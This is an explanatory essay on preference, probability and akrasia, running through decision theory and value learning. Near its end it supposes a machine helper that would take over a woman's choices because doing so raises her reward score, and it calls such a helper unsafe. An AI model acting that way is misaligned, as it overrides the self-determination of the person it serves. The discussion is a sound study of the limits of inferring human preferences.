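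She still goes left, since 0.97 is more than 0.29, but her beliefs are very different. Before the rotation, she thought the worlds equally likely whichever road she took. Afterwards, her choice is evidence about which world she is in. The probability that she is in Left World is 0.25 if she goes left and 0.69 if she goes right.

It seems odd that someone with these beliefs would still go left, since going left suggests that the golden city isn't there. The values compensate for this because the gap between the two roads has grown from 2 to 4 in Left World, but only from 1 to about 1.45 in Right World. Demski admitted he had no good intuitive account of what such an agent would be thinking.

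### Objections to the rotation

One commenter could not make sense of the example, asking why the traveller should give probabilities to her own actions when she is about to choose between them, and how her choice could be correlated with facts she doesn't know. The philosopher Isaac Levi had made a similar complaint about Jeffrey's theory, arguing that probabilities for one's own acts have no sensible interpretation. James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that such probabilities are meaningful and that deliberation often needs them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*.

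Demski answered that the probabilities of the actions make no difference to the decision. If the traveller were 90 per cent sure that she would go left, with the two worlds still equally likely on either road, *P* and *Q* for the left road would grow by the same factor, so their ratio would stay at 0.25. He accepted that the correlation was strange, but thought it followed from the theory.

Savage's theory excludes the rotation because it gives a state of the world the same probability whatever the agent does. Left World therefore can't be 25 per cent likely on one road and 69 per cent likely on the other. Demski considers it cheating to choose axioms that rule the rotation out. But Savage's assumption seems sensible for someone at a fork, because turning left doesn't change the map. It is less sensible when an agent's choice is evidence about its surroundings. For example, someone who feels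 like staying in bed may be falling ill. Savage's axioms don't exclude Karni's rescaling, so they remove only some of the freedom.

The range of the traveller's values also limits the rotation. The new probability of an event is its old probability multiplied by *a* + *bV*. When *b* is negative, as in the example, an event with a large enough value would get a negative probability, as would a bad enough event when *b* is positive. The traveller's values run from −1 to 1, so she can turn the diagram by anything less than 45 degrees either way. If her values had no upper or lower limit, *b* would have to be zero, and her probabilities would be fixed.

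*An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* distinguishes the same two cases. In one, the ranking fixes the probabilities, and only the zero and unit of utility can be chosen freely. In the other, the probabilities can change too, and the utilities follow a fractional formula like the one for *V*′. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions that including the agent's judgements of which events are more likely among the basic data is another way to remove this freedom.

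Such judgements would be new information. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, cite a proof that on the kind of domain Jeffrey uses, two probability functions that rank all propositions in the same order of likelihood are identical. So if preferences leave more than one probability function open, they don't always settle which of two events the agent thinks more likely. In the table, the badlands and the golden city are equally probable before the rotation, and afterwards the badlands are almost four times as probable.

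If we asked the traveller, she would presumably say that the worlds are equally likely whichever road she takes. Her answer would be good evidence against the rotated description as an account of her thinking, but it wouldn't affect the claim about preference, because both descriptions produce the same ordering of events.

### Probability as a degree of caring

Wei Dai connects beliefs and values more radically in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, which considers four readings of the probabilities an agent gives to possible worlds. They might express beliefs about which world is real or, if all of them are real, about which one the agent is in. They might also measure how real each world is. On the reading Dai leans towards, all possible worlds are real, and each world's probability measures how much the agent *cares* about it. The traveller's 0.5 for Left World would then mean that she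 gives half of her total concern to what happens there.

His reason is that any prior seems arbitrary. An arbitrary belief about which world is real looks like a mistake, whereas people may be entitled to arbitrary values. He admits that this might only add to the many hard problems people already have about values.

A commenter objected that if there is no fact about which world is real, he might as well adopt a "wishful thinking" prior and care only about worlds where everything goes his way. Dai replied that the commenter also cares about worlds that are harder to improve, so this is not his actual prior, and that changing it for comfort would be like changing one's utility function so that everything has infinite utility. Dai then asked whether he would spend all his money on lottery tickets if someone proved that all possible worlds are real. If not, he already cares about the worlds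 in which he would lose.

The commenter thought this was a good point but wasn't fully persuaded. When he was younger, he tried wishing for things, and it didn't work. He took this as evidence that he lives in a world where wishing fails, which comes close to saying that one particular world is real.

Another participant noticed how similar Dai's idea was to Nesov's measures. In a later comment, Nesov wrote that neither probability nor utility is more objective than the other, but that someone with a *given* preference is not free to use a probability that disagrees with it. The rotation allows many probabilities because it changes the utilities to match. If the traveller kept her original utilities and raised the probability of Right World from 0.5 to 0.8, the left road would be worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2 and the right road 0.2. She would turn right, so she would have a different preference.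 Most people start with only a world and a vague idea of how to act in it, and Nesov added that probability is much more of a separate matter for anyone in that position.

In a recent series of posts, David Matolcsi, building on Dai's work, argues that probability is the wrong concept for some questions. He is sympathetic to defining a probability by the odds at which someone would bet, but the value of the prize can depend on the outcome, which is state-dependent utility again. A promise of ten dollars if there is hyperinflation isn't worth much, because ten dollars would then buy very little. To avoid this, he imagines a prize whose value is unaffected by events on Earth, such as a happy planet appearing somewhere far away.

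He also discusses the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking a drug makes her forget it. The puzzle is what probability she should give to heads when she wakes. Suppose at each waking she chooses between getting a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one with probability *r*. Her probability of heads is the *r* at which she is indifferent between the two.

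If two identical chocolates, both forgotten, are twice as good as one, the bet on heads is worth ½ and the other is worth ½*r* + ½ × 2*r* = 1.5*r*, so she is indifferent when *r* is 1/3. But if having the same experience twice is no better than having it once, all that matters is whether she gets any chocolate. The other bet gives her a ½*r* + ½(1 − (1 − *r*)²) chance of that, which equals ½ when *r* is about 0.38. By this definition, her probability for a coin toss depends on how she values repeated experiences.

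Even the distant planet doesn't help with the question of whether we live in a computer simulation, because it isn't clear whether the planet should appear inside or outside the simulation. Matolcsi still uses probabilities for ordinary questions, such as whether to take an umbrella, but for the strangest ones he would ask directly which action leads to a better world.

Some readers thought he had shown only that bets are a poor *definition* of probability. How likely something is and what someone would stake on it are different ideas, even if the numbers usually match. Another reader objected to the word "caring". He expects the sun to rise tomorrow because he accepts certain norms for learning from experience, not because he cares more about worlds in which it rises. That seems right about the sun, and about the two roads if the traveller has a map. Caring is more plausible for a strict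 prior, the kind the wiki's editors meant, because the agent has no evidence to learn from yet.

### Preference as a definition

Nesov later proposed a notion of preference that no longer separates beliefs from utilities. It extends the approach of *Controlling Constant Programs*, an earlier LessWrong post in which an agent has to work out how outcomes depend on its actions. The agent reasons in a formal theory that contains the symbol A for the action it will actually take and the symbol U for the utility that will actually result. The definition of A describes the agent, and Nesov calls the definition of U the agent's *preference*.

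For the traveller at the fork, a definition of U might be

U = ½ × (value of where road A leads in Left World) + ½ × (value of where road A leads in Right World)

From this she can prove that if A is left, then U is ½ × 1 − ½ × 0.5 = 0.25, and that if A is right, then U is −0.25. She takes the action with the higher proven utility, so she goes left. The definition of U contains both her beliefs about the worlds and what she values in them, and she needs both to calculate U. The definition doesn't have to label any part as a probability. If she replaced "½ × 1" with "0.1 × 5", she could still prove the same things about the roads.

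The traveller's choice depends more on how U is defined in terms of the world and her action than on the value U takes. Once she has gone left, U is 0.25. If her preference had simply been "U = 0.25", U would have had the same value, but she would have had no reason to choose one road over the other.

For a similar reason, she must not know what she will do before she decides. In logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. If she already knew she would go left, she could prove that going right would bring her a utility of a million, or any other number. Nesov's agent avoids this by stopping its search for proofs before it can work out its own action.

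In this framework the agent has to discover its utility function, which gives a utility for each action, from the two definitions. Nesov's notion is broader than the wiki's pair of a prior and a utility function, because a definition of U need not mention probabilities or even describe a world that runs like a computer program. But it requires an agent that reasons by formal proof about an exact definition of what it wants, and nobody has such a definition for a person. An agent may also run out of time before it has proved anything useful. With a more complicated map, the traveller might have to set off before finishing her calculations, and take the road that is worse by her own preference.

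## A person who means one thing and does another: in what sense preference is normative

The traveller who ran out of time took a road that was worse by her own preference. People can also act against a preference when they have plenty of time and all the facts. Suppose a smoker decides on Sunday to stop, throws away her cigarettes and pays £60 for a course at a clinic. On Wednesday evening she buys a new packet, while still thinking that she should stop. Philosophers call this *akrasia*, or weakness of will.

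The wiki's steering test gives two results for her. If the nearest shop is closed, she walks to the next one, and if that has run out of her brand, she buys another, so she steers towards cigarettes. But when the course doesn't help, she tries patches, and when the patches don't help, she asks her husband to hide her lighter, so she also steers towards quitting. Which of these she prefers may depend on what "normative" means in the wiki's description of preference as "a normative side of optimization".

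### What "normative" could mean

Calling preference normative might mean that a preference sets the standard by which an agent's own actions succeed or fail. If a smoker goes out for cigarettes and comes home with only matches, she has failed by that standard, whether or not anyone approves of smoking.

On another reading, a preference is what the agent would want after reflection. The smoker would then prefer whatever she would settle on if she knew more and thought for longer, which might well be to stop smoking.

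Or the editors might have had rules of coherence in mind, such as transitivity. These rules apply to the preferences themselves, so a collector who prefers one stamp to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first breaks them whatever she does next.

In the phrase "normative side of optimization", "normative" only has to mean that there is a standard of success. As with the bookshelf, measuring optimisation requires an ordering of outcomes, but the agent doesn't have to endorse that ordering on reflection. A burglar who tries one window after another is optimising, even if he would be ashamed of the burglary after an hour's thought.

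A standard of success requires some coherence. If an agent has finitely many options and its strict preferences never run in a circle, at least one option is beaten by no other, and the agent succeeds by choosing such an option. In a circle, every option loses to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Warren Quinn's example of a man with a device in his body that has settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. Each step adds negligible pain, so each week he would rather have the money. He may end up in so much pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0. By his own ranking, every setting is worse than some other, so there is no right place for him to stop. A smoker who tells herself that one more cigarette will make no difference is in a similar position.

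The philosopher Donald Davidson held that transitivity is part of what "prefer" means. He argued that if "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what we were measuring when we assigned lengths, and that the same is true of "preferred to". This seems too strong, since Quinn's man is easy to understand. A safer claim is that a circular ranking gives an agent no guidance. A gap in a ranking does less harm, because the delivery robot with a range of weights could still reject its worst plans.

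### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at, separates what a person chooses from what he wants. In its example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his *volition*. Giving him box A would not help him. He would be disappointed and wish he had chosen differently, and he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

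Fred's preference supports two verdicts on his choice. Suppose he thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the diamond is in box A and a 30 per cent chance that it is in box B, and the diamond has a utility of 100 for him. Box A then has an expected utility of 70 and box B of 30, so he was right to ask for A given what he knew. But box A is empty, which is the worst result he could get by the same preference. The wiki's version of preference can account for both verdicts because it includes Fred's prior rather than his current guess. An agent's prior and utilities together determine what it would do after any evidence, so they already imply that Fred would take box B if someone lifted the lids. We can therefore say that he wants box B without imagining a Fred with better desires.

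The smoker's case is harder, because she already knows what smoking does to her. Yudkowsky describes a case closer to hers, in which Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says he wants to stop Steve from hurting other people, but his real motive is hatred. He believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because "we may want things we don't want to want". To reach this verdict, Yudkowsky has to imagine a change in Fred's character as well as in his information.

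Yudkowsky uses the word *distance* for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Box B is a short distance away, since Fred would agree at once. Sparing Steve is a medium distance away, because Fred would need a lot of education and argument before it seemed obvious. A result is a long distance away if the present Fred could not understand it at all. Yudkowsky also uses *muddle* for wishes that conflict whatever happens. A smoker is muddled if she resents her husband for hiding the lighter but would also resent him for handing it over.

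He advises people acting for their friends to depart only slightly from what those friends say they want. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept his decision. By this rule, a friend may remind the smoker of what she decided on Sunday. But if she replies that she has thought it over and would rather smoke, the friend can't hide her cigarettes and claim to be acting on her behalf.

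### What her behaviour reveals

A blunter answer is that the smoker prefers to smoke, because that is what she does. *Akrasia as revealed preference* (2009), a short blog post, argues that people who don't do what they claim to want are lying to others, and probably to themselves. It quotes a LessWrong commenter who disagreed, saying that he often did easy things he enjoyed less than the more demanding ones he was putting off. So if choices reveal preferences, a person can prefer what they enjoy less.

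*Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, an essay by Scott Alexander, considers the idea that people who complain of akrasia may be signalling preferences that others approve of while acting on different ones. The signal works better if they believe it themselves. The economist Bryan Caplan holds a similar view about much of what people say about self-control. A LessWrong contributor applied the idea to smoking. On this view, a smoker prefers smoking just as a jogger prefers jogging, but because smoking has a worse reputation, she does better to present it as something she can't help, while the jogger can boast about jogging.

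If this were the full explanation, people would have little reason to struggle when nobody was watching. Alexander argued from his own experience that people do struggle in private. He admitted that he might be saying so to look good, and could only ask readers whether they had the same experience or had caught someone else doing it. Defenders can answer that a person who believes her own signal will keep it up when she is alone. But then it is hard to see what private behaviour could count against the theory.

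The smoker's £60 payment is a better objection, because it was also something she did. On Johanna Thoma's behavioural reading, the course she chose on Sunday counts as much as the packet she chose on Wednesday. A theorist can account for both choices, as with Thoma's coffee and tea, by saying that she prefers a cigarette when she is tired after work and an appointment at the clinic when she is rested. This may be enough to predict how many cigarettes the corner shop will sell, but it doesn't show which purchase was the mistake, if either was.

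Another LessWrong contributor proposed separate names for the two ideas. *R-preferences*, named after rational choice theory, are those an observer would infer by treating everything a person does as rational. He thought his own were extremely convoluted and would have to refer to particular times to be consistent. *I-preferences*, named for the "ideal self", are what a person experiences a desire for, or would with enough insight into herself, whether or not the desire affects her behaviour. The first half of this definition includes the smoker's craving, because she experiences it as a desire. The second half excludes it only if more insight would turn her against smoking.

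### Desires people would rather be without

In a later essay on whether people have goals, Alexander argued that many urges are not preferences. When he is on a diet and sees a cookie in front of him, he feels an urge to eat it. But he would have no urge to press a red button that moved a cookie from the shop to his stomach, and he would gladly press a green button that removed the urge. A boy who wants to be an astronaut, by contrast, would press a button that made him one and avoid a button that took away the wish.

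A commenter objected that if he wanted heroin, he would think of creative new ways to get it, but would also press a button to stop wanting it. Alexander conceded that his model was too simple.

| Desire | Would find new ways to satisfy it | Would press a button to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A cookie during a diet | No | Yes |
| Heroin | Yes | Yes |
| Becoming an astronaut | Yes | No |

The smoker who walks on to the next shop belongs with the heroin case. Adjusting her route to get cigarettes shows that her desire for them is more than a reflex, but it doesn't show that she is glad to have that desire.

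The smoker's willingness to lose her desire for cigarettes does not show that the desire is unreal either. Someone with a headache wants an aspirin only as a means to end the headache, and would happily press a button that ended both the headache and her wish for the aspirin. The smoker may likewise want cigarettes only to relieve her craving. Some people also avoid remedies for habits they dislike. One commenter hated his habit of procrastinating but shied away from trying remedies "out of fear they might actually work".

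In the first of his essays, Alexander sided with the conscious mind because it is potentially rational and knows about morality. The economist Robin Hanson was among those who thought this unfair to the unconscious mind. Dai's *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* favours the unconscious mind, describing it as a "master" with the true final values and the conscious mind as a "slave" with merely instrumental ones. Nobody takes one subroutine's task to be the purpose of the whole program, so why should the conscious part be different? One possible answer is that only conscious beings matter morally, but that gives other people a reason to care about the conscious part without telling us what the whole person is steering towards.

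A commenter on Alexander's first essay rejected the division, arguing that a drunk's preference to drink and his preference that nobody think he wants to drink belong to the same system. This is the closest of these views to the wiki's "sum total". But as with the delivery robot, we also need to know how the parts combine, and in the smoker the result seems to change between Sunday and Wednesday.

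### From a distance and close up

One common explanation for such changes is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value steeply over the first part of a delay and more slowly after that. A simple version of the formula is

value now = value on arrival / (1 + delay in days)

Suppose a cigarette is worth 4 to the smoker when she smokes it, and refusing it brings a benefit worth 10 three days later. On Wednesday evening the cigarette is worth 4 and refusing it is worth 10/4 = 2.5, so she smokes. On Sunday evening, three days earlier, the cigarette is worth 4/4 = 1 and refusing it is worth 10/7, or about 1.4, so she resolves to refuse it.

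If she took a fixed 10 per cent off the value of each option for each day of delay, she would not change her mind, because both values would shrink in the same proportion. Refusing would be worth about 7.3 against 4 on Wednesday, and 5.3 against 2.9 on Sunday.

If the hyperbolic account is right, the smoker may never act against her own judgement, because by Wednesday evening her judgement has changed. *Akrasia and irrationality*, a chapter in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action*, raises a similar doubt about weakness of will in general. Philosophers often assume that the agent would sincerely agree that she should do otherwise, but she might be deceiving herself, or be confused, or have changed her mind.

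In a more recent LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that the urge to smoke contains a false prediction that smoking will be good. Another replied that the prediction is usually true in the short run. The smoker will feel better and more in control, and if she goes outside with other people, she also gets a break and some company. The prediction that she will regret it later is also true, so correcting her beliefs may not settle which ranking should take priority. She probably holds Sunday's ranking at most other times and makes plans to carry it out, which is some evidence about what she wants overall. But it isn't obvious that a ranking should take priority because she holds it for more hours of the week.

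### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Even when no temptation is involved, people's choices can conflict with the values they state. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with almost equal average winnings. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, an average gain of $3.95. The riskier bet gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2, an average of $3.94.

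In their first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair and, separately, stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Every time they chose the safer bet, 127 of the students (73 per cent) reversed themselves by asking a higher price for the riskier one.

Suppose a student chooses the safer bet but asks $3.50 for it and $5 for the other. If her prices measure what the bets are worth to her, she values the riskier bet more, which contradicts her choice. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought someone setting a price starts from the amount she could win and doesn't lower it enough to allow for the odds. They thought she gives the odds more weight when she chooses.

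In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that the effect came from flaws in the experiments, such as a lack of real money at stake. In their first experiment, students with no money at stake put a higher price on the riskier bet in 56 per cent of the cases where they had chosen the safer one. With real money at stake, the figure rose to 70 per cent. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found the effect among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

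When a student's choice and her price rank the options differently, the way the experimenter asks seems to help produce each ranking. She is not weak-willed, and there is no obvious reason to treat either the choice or the price as her real preference and the other as a distortion.

### A preference that nobody knows

When Nesov argued on LessWrong about whether people can change their own preferences, another participant said that it depends on the definition. If a person's preference is whatever her behaviour happens to optimise, the participant said, it changes all the time whether she wants it to or not, so a change is not interesting. Nesov replied that preference is something to work out, not something to modify or read off from behaviour. An agent can have a completely fixed preference and still not know everything about it.

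He compared this to a computer program. A program could, for example, check each even number from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The code determines whether the program will ever stop, but nobody knows the answer, because mathematicians have found neither an exception nor a proof that none exists. Running the program for longer may reveal more of what the code implies, but it doesn't change the code. In the same way, an argument that persuades the smoker to stop might show her what she preferred all along.

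The other participant came to think they disagreed about how human minds are built. A designed agent could keep its preferences separate from its memory and planning, so one could ask how it would behave with different preferences and everything else the same. A person's preferences are mixed up with everything else in her mind, so hunger or tiredness can affect even her conclusions about morality. Nesov regarded a rational agent as something that irrational agents aspire to be but never become. He wrote that what they want to become isn't directly related to what they appear to strive towards. He finally said he would leave the discussion until the other participant took seriously his claim that preference is not to be modified.

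Nesov's view is therefore closer to the reading on which preference is what an agent would want after reflection, except that he sees reflection as discovery. The comparison with a program shows that a preference could be both fixed and unknown, but not that people have such a preference. A program runs by exact rules, so there is a fact about what it will do at its millionth step. There are no comparable rules for how a person should reflect. The smoker might decide one thing after a week of reading medical statistics and another after a week with friends who smoke.

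Yudkowsky recognises both difficulties. He uses *spread* for cases where what a person would want becomes unpredictable or random. He also points out that someone could imagine Fred replaced with a potted plant, interpret the waving of its leaves, and call the result Fred's volition. He proposes reflecting on Fred's behalf as Fred himself would wish, which helps only as far as Fred has settled wishes about how that reflection should be done.

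*Thoughts on defining human preferences* suggests that people who work on AI safety may focus too much on discovering our preferences and too little on creating them. This fits the betting experiments, because a student seeing a bet for the first time probably has no exact price for it until someone asks her to name one.

### How steering could set a standard

Calling preference normative invites an obvious objection. The smoker goes from shop to shop until she finds cigarettes, but it doesn't follow that she ought to have them. This reflects a general point associated with David Hume, that we can't derive an "ought" from an "is" alone. The wiki's oldest wording mentions only the states an entity pushes reality into, so it seems unable to provide any standard.

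One answer is that an agent corrects its course as it steers, and its corrections show what counts as failure for it. Two people in another LessWrong debate discussed two machines that paint everything blue. Suppose someone installs a button that changes human brains so that everything looks blue. One machine presses the button and stops painting, while the other ignores it and keeps painting. If, across many other changes, the first machine always does whatever makes the most things look blue to people, then an unpainted wall that looks blue is not a failure for it. We can infer this from the machine's behavior without taking a view on whether things should look blue.

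A second difficulty is that a preference can be a standard only if the agent can fall short of it. If preference includes every disposition, it also includes slips. The friend who takes a wrong turn because he is tired would then be acting exactly as his preference implied, and could never make a mistake. The wiki's "sum total" therefore fits its "normative side" only if some dispositions count as failures to carry out the preference. A natural proposal is to count those whose effects the agent would undo once it noticed them, as when the friend turns the car round or Fred gives back the empty box.

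The proposal gives conflicting results for the smoker. She throws away her cigarettes on Sunday and replaces them on Wednesday, so her steering provides two standards and no way to choose between them. To say that she prefers to stop, one has to add a further claim, such as that her judgement after reflection has more authority than her craving, and that on reflection she would judge against smoking.

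Even a clear standard may not give an agent a reason to meet it. One LessWrong contributor argued that only goals, desires and preferences can provide normativity, because the other proposed sources either don't provide it or don't exist. He asked why divine commands or intrinsic value should count as sources when facts about which arrangements of marbles resemble Penélope Cruz do not. One could ask the same about facts about steering. The best reply is that an agent's preference, unlike the marbles, already moves it to act. This explains why the standard matters to the agent, but not whether the agent has a *good* reason to follow it. The wiki's phrase doesn't require that stronger claim.

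A standard that depends on an agent's preference isn't arbitrary for that agent. A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* worried that Dai's reading of probability as caring would make the difference between a creationist and a rational atheist a matter of taste. Dai replied that the right beliefs and decisions would still depend in a lawful way on a person's preferences. As long as Fred wants the diamond, he can't make box A the right box by deciding that it is.

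But the standard applies only to the agent whose preference it is. The burglar fails by his own standard when the window won't open, but his failure gives the householder no reason to unlock it. Yudkowsky says he would not kill Steve on Fred's behalf in any case, because he need not help people in ways that conflict with his own ethics. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues oppose approaches to AI that treat human preferences as normatively basic, and they count antisocial preferences among the difficulties such approaches face. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people believe that well-being consists in satisfying just any preference, though some philosophers defend more refined versions of this view.

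The smoker's husband, who has her lighter, can tell from her behaviour what would count as success for her on Sunday and what would on Wednesday. Whether he should give the lighter back also depends on what he promised her and on what he thinks is good for her.

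## An observer working out what a person wants: why behaviour does not fix the parts

Even if the smoker's husband knew everything his wife did that week, he would still have to decide which of her purchases was the mistake. Anyone who wants to help another person faces decisions like this, because the same behaviour can come from different wants combined with different ways of acting on them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed that behaviour alone puts no limit on what a person might want, and that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this.

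### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into two parts. A *reward function* R gives each action in each situation a number for how good it is by the agent's standards. A *planner* p turns a reward function into a *policy*, a rule that says what the agent does in every situation. The planner contains all the agent's skill, and also its biases and mistakes. If π is the policy an observer sees, a planner and a reward function fit it when

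p(R) = π

Suppose a man in an office canteen always takes cake over fruit. At least three pairs fit his behaviour.

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | What he takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Takes the worst option | −1 | 0 | Cake |
| Takes cake whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Cake |

The first pair describes a man who likes cake and is good at getting it. The second describes a man who dislikes cake and reliably does what is worst for him. The third describes a man who wants nothing and reaches for cake much as the blue-minimising robot fires at blue.

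Watching him for longer doesn't show whether he likes cake. Suppose the canteen runs out and he walks to another building for cake. If he hated cake, a planner that always chose the worst action would send him there too. Saying that he likes cake is also behaviour, and such a planner might well make him say it, since it will bring him more cake. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation could add nothing.

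With only two desserts, the man might rank cake higher, rank fruit higher, or rank them equal. A planner assigns a choice of cake or fruit to each ranking, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 planners and 24 pairs of a ranking and a planner. Seeing him take cake rules out 12 pairs and leaves four for each ranking. An observer who started out thinking all 24 pairs equally likely would learn nothing about which dessert he prefers.

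The general theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the given policy.

This matters to someone who has to choose the man's dessert. If rewards run from −1 to 1, the largest possible loss is 2, as when he wants cake, worth 1, and gets fruit, worth −1. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1, whichever he likes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that, without further assumptions, no strategy can guarantee a loss smaller than half the largest possible loss.

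### Why simplicity doesn't single out the sensible pair

When several theories fit the evidence equally well, people usually choose the simplest. The description test for the airport drive relied on this. But "he hates airports and always does what he hates" predicts the friend's trips as well as "he wants to reach the airport" does, and is hardly any longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it (its *Kolmogorov complexity*). They prove that pairs like the three in the table are always among the simplest that fit the person's behaviour.

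Suppose the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits everything the man does, in the canteen and elsewhere, takes 10,000 bits. Applying the planner to the reward function gives his policy, and the instruction to do this takes, say, 40 bits. Another instruction of, say, 40 bits turns the policy into a planner that ignores rewards. A reward function that is zero everywhere adds almost no bits. The pair in which he wants nothing therefore takes at most about 10,080 bits, whichever pair we started from.

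We could instead turn the policy into a reward function that rewards whatever he does, like the blue-minimising robot's utility function U. If we add a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward, we describe him as perfectly rational. If we then reverse the signs of both parts, we describe him as perfectly anti-rational.

The figures are invented, but the proof requires a language in which these operations are short. Someone could design a language in which "0" stood for the sensible pair and every other pair took millions of bits. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, so Armstrong and Mindermann use a working definition, under which the operations add at most a small constant number of bits. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, since "ignore the input" and "change the sign" are short in all of them.

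Even when an account gets all of a person's biases right, reversing the signs of its planner and its reward function produces an account of about the same length in which she wants the exact opposite. This result limits the difference in length but doesn't establish which account is shorter, so length could favour either. A small difference can still matter, because on the usual way of turning length into probability, each extra bit halves a theory's chances, so ten bits make it about a thousand times less likely.

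Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible account of a person is much more complex than the simplest ones. One of their examples is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of a buyer has to specify how much of each price was bias, while an account in which she is perfectly rational can leave this out. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. A sensible account therefore seems to contain information that isn't in the behaviour.

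This is persuasive for people, but less so for simple agents. If we only need to explain the man's choice of cake, the sensible pair is probably the first in the table, which is already simple. The smoker is a better example. On a simple account, she rationally wanted the clinic on Sunday and the cigarettes on Wednesday, so she made no mistake.

Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. Counting running time as well as length still favours the planner that ignores rewards, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes the pairs in the table, but using one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest could satisfy the requirement.

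### What the whole leaves open

Part of this supports the wiki's view of preference as a sum total, and is a reason to use the word "preference" for the whole. Every pair of wants and ways of acting that fits the agent's behaviour gives the same policy, so an observer can know what the two jointly produce without knowing how to divide them. Similarly, different mixtures of probability and utility gave the same ranking at the fork in the road.

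Real observers rarely see all of an agent's behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) make generous assumptions about an AI system. Its model of the world correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where people have observed it, it always chooses the best decision according to that model, and observers can see how well each decision turns out. Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Doctors consider using it for patients whose blood pressure is held at a fixed level by a separate drug. Two models of the world can fit everything the doctors have seen but favour opposite treatments for these patients. On a scale from −1 to 1, the system might rate the second treatment anywhere from 0.4 worse than the first to 0.8 better. In other cases the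 range is narrow enough to rule out a decision.

An observer who knew the man's entire policy would still need to know the parts to help him. Suppose we could replace his planner with one that always takes the best option. He would still take cake under the first pair in the table, but he would take fruit under the second and have no reason to choose either under the third. An assistant ordering his lunch would also need to know which pair is correct, since it should bring cake under the first and fruit under the second.

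An observer can't work out what a person wants by teaching him to choose better and watching what he does, because his policy already includes what he would do after any lesson, drug or advertisement. If he takes fruit after a course on nutrition, the course may have corrected a mistake or introduced one. Which it did depends on what he wanted in the first place, and that is what the observer is trying to find out.

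Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same reasoning to manipulation. Suppose someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. On one account, she now wants the product and is acting rationally. On another, her wants are unchanged and the advertisement has overridden them. On the second account, we can say that something has gone wrong, because her behaviour now scores poorly on her own reward function.

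However, a machine helper that knew her reward function could still be unsafe. Suppose she does what is best for her eight times out of ten when left alone, and the machine could take over her choices and get all ten right. If it counted only her reward, it would take over. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their framework cannot yet represent mental integrity or self-determination.

### What behaviour shows if the planner is given

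Most research avoids the problem by assuming a planner. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning that infers reward functions from behaviour, usually assumes that the agent acts optimally or nearly so. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what an observer with unlimited data would still be uncertain about under several such assumptions.

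If the man is perfectly rational and always takes cake, we learn that he likes it better but not by how much. If he makes mistakes at random, we may learn more. A common model, *Boltzmann rationality*, uses the same formula as the mouse looking for cheese:

odds of cake over fruit = exp(β × (reward of cake − reward of fruit))

If he takes cake on four days out of five, the odds of cake over fruit are 4 to 1. If β is 1, cake must be better by log 4, or about 1.39. Similarly, noisy judgements about which of two courses of events is better can reveal more than perfect ones, because people make more mistakes when the values are close. But the inference depends on β, and if β is 2, the difference is only 0.69. If β is −1, as with the anti-rational planner, the difference is −1.39 and he likes fruit better.

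Even with β given, two kinds of uncertainty remain. One is *potential shaping*, in which

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

Here Φ is any function that gives each state a number, and γ is the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Suppose we ignore the delay, and Φ is 5 at the cake counter and 0 elsewhere. The man gains 5 by arriving at the counter and loses 5 by leaving it. These cancel on every trip, so an observer can't tell from his behaviour whether he likes arriving and dislikes leaving, or is indifferent to both.

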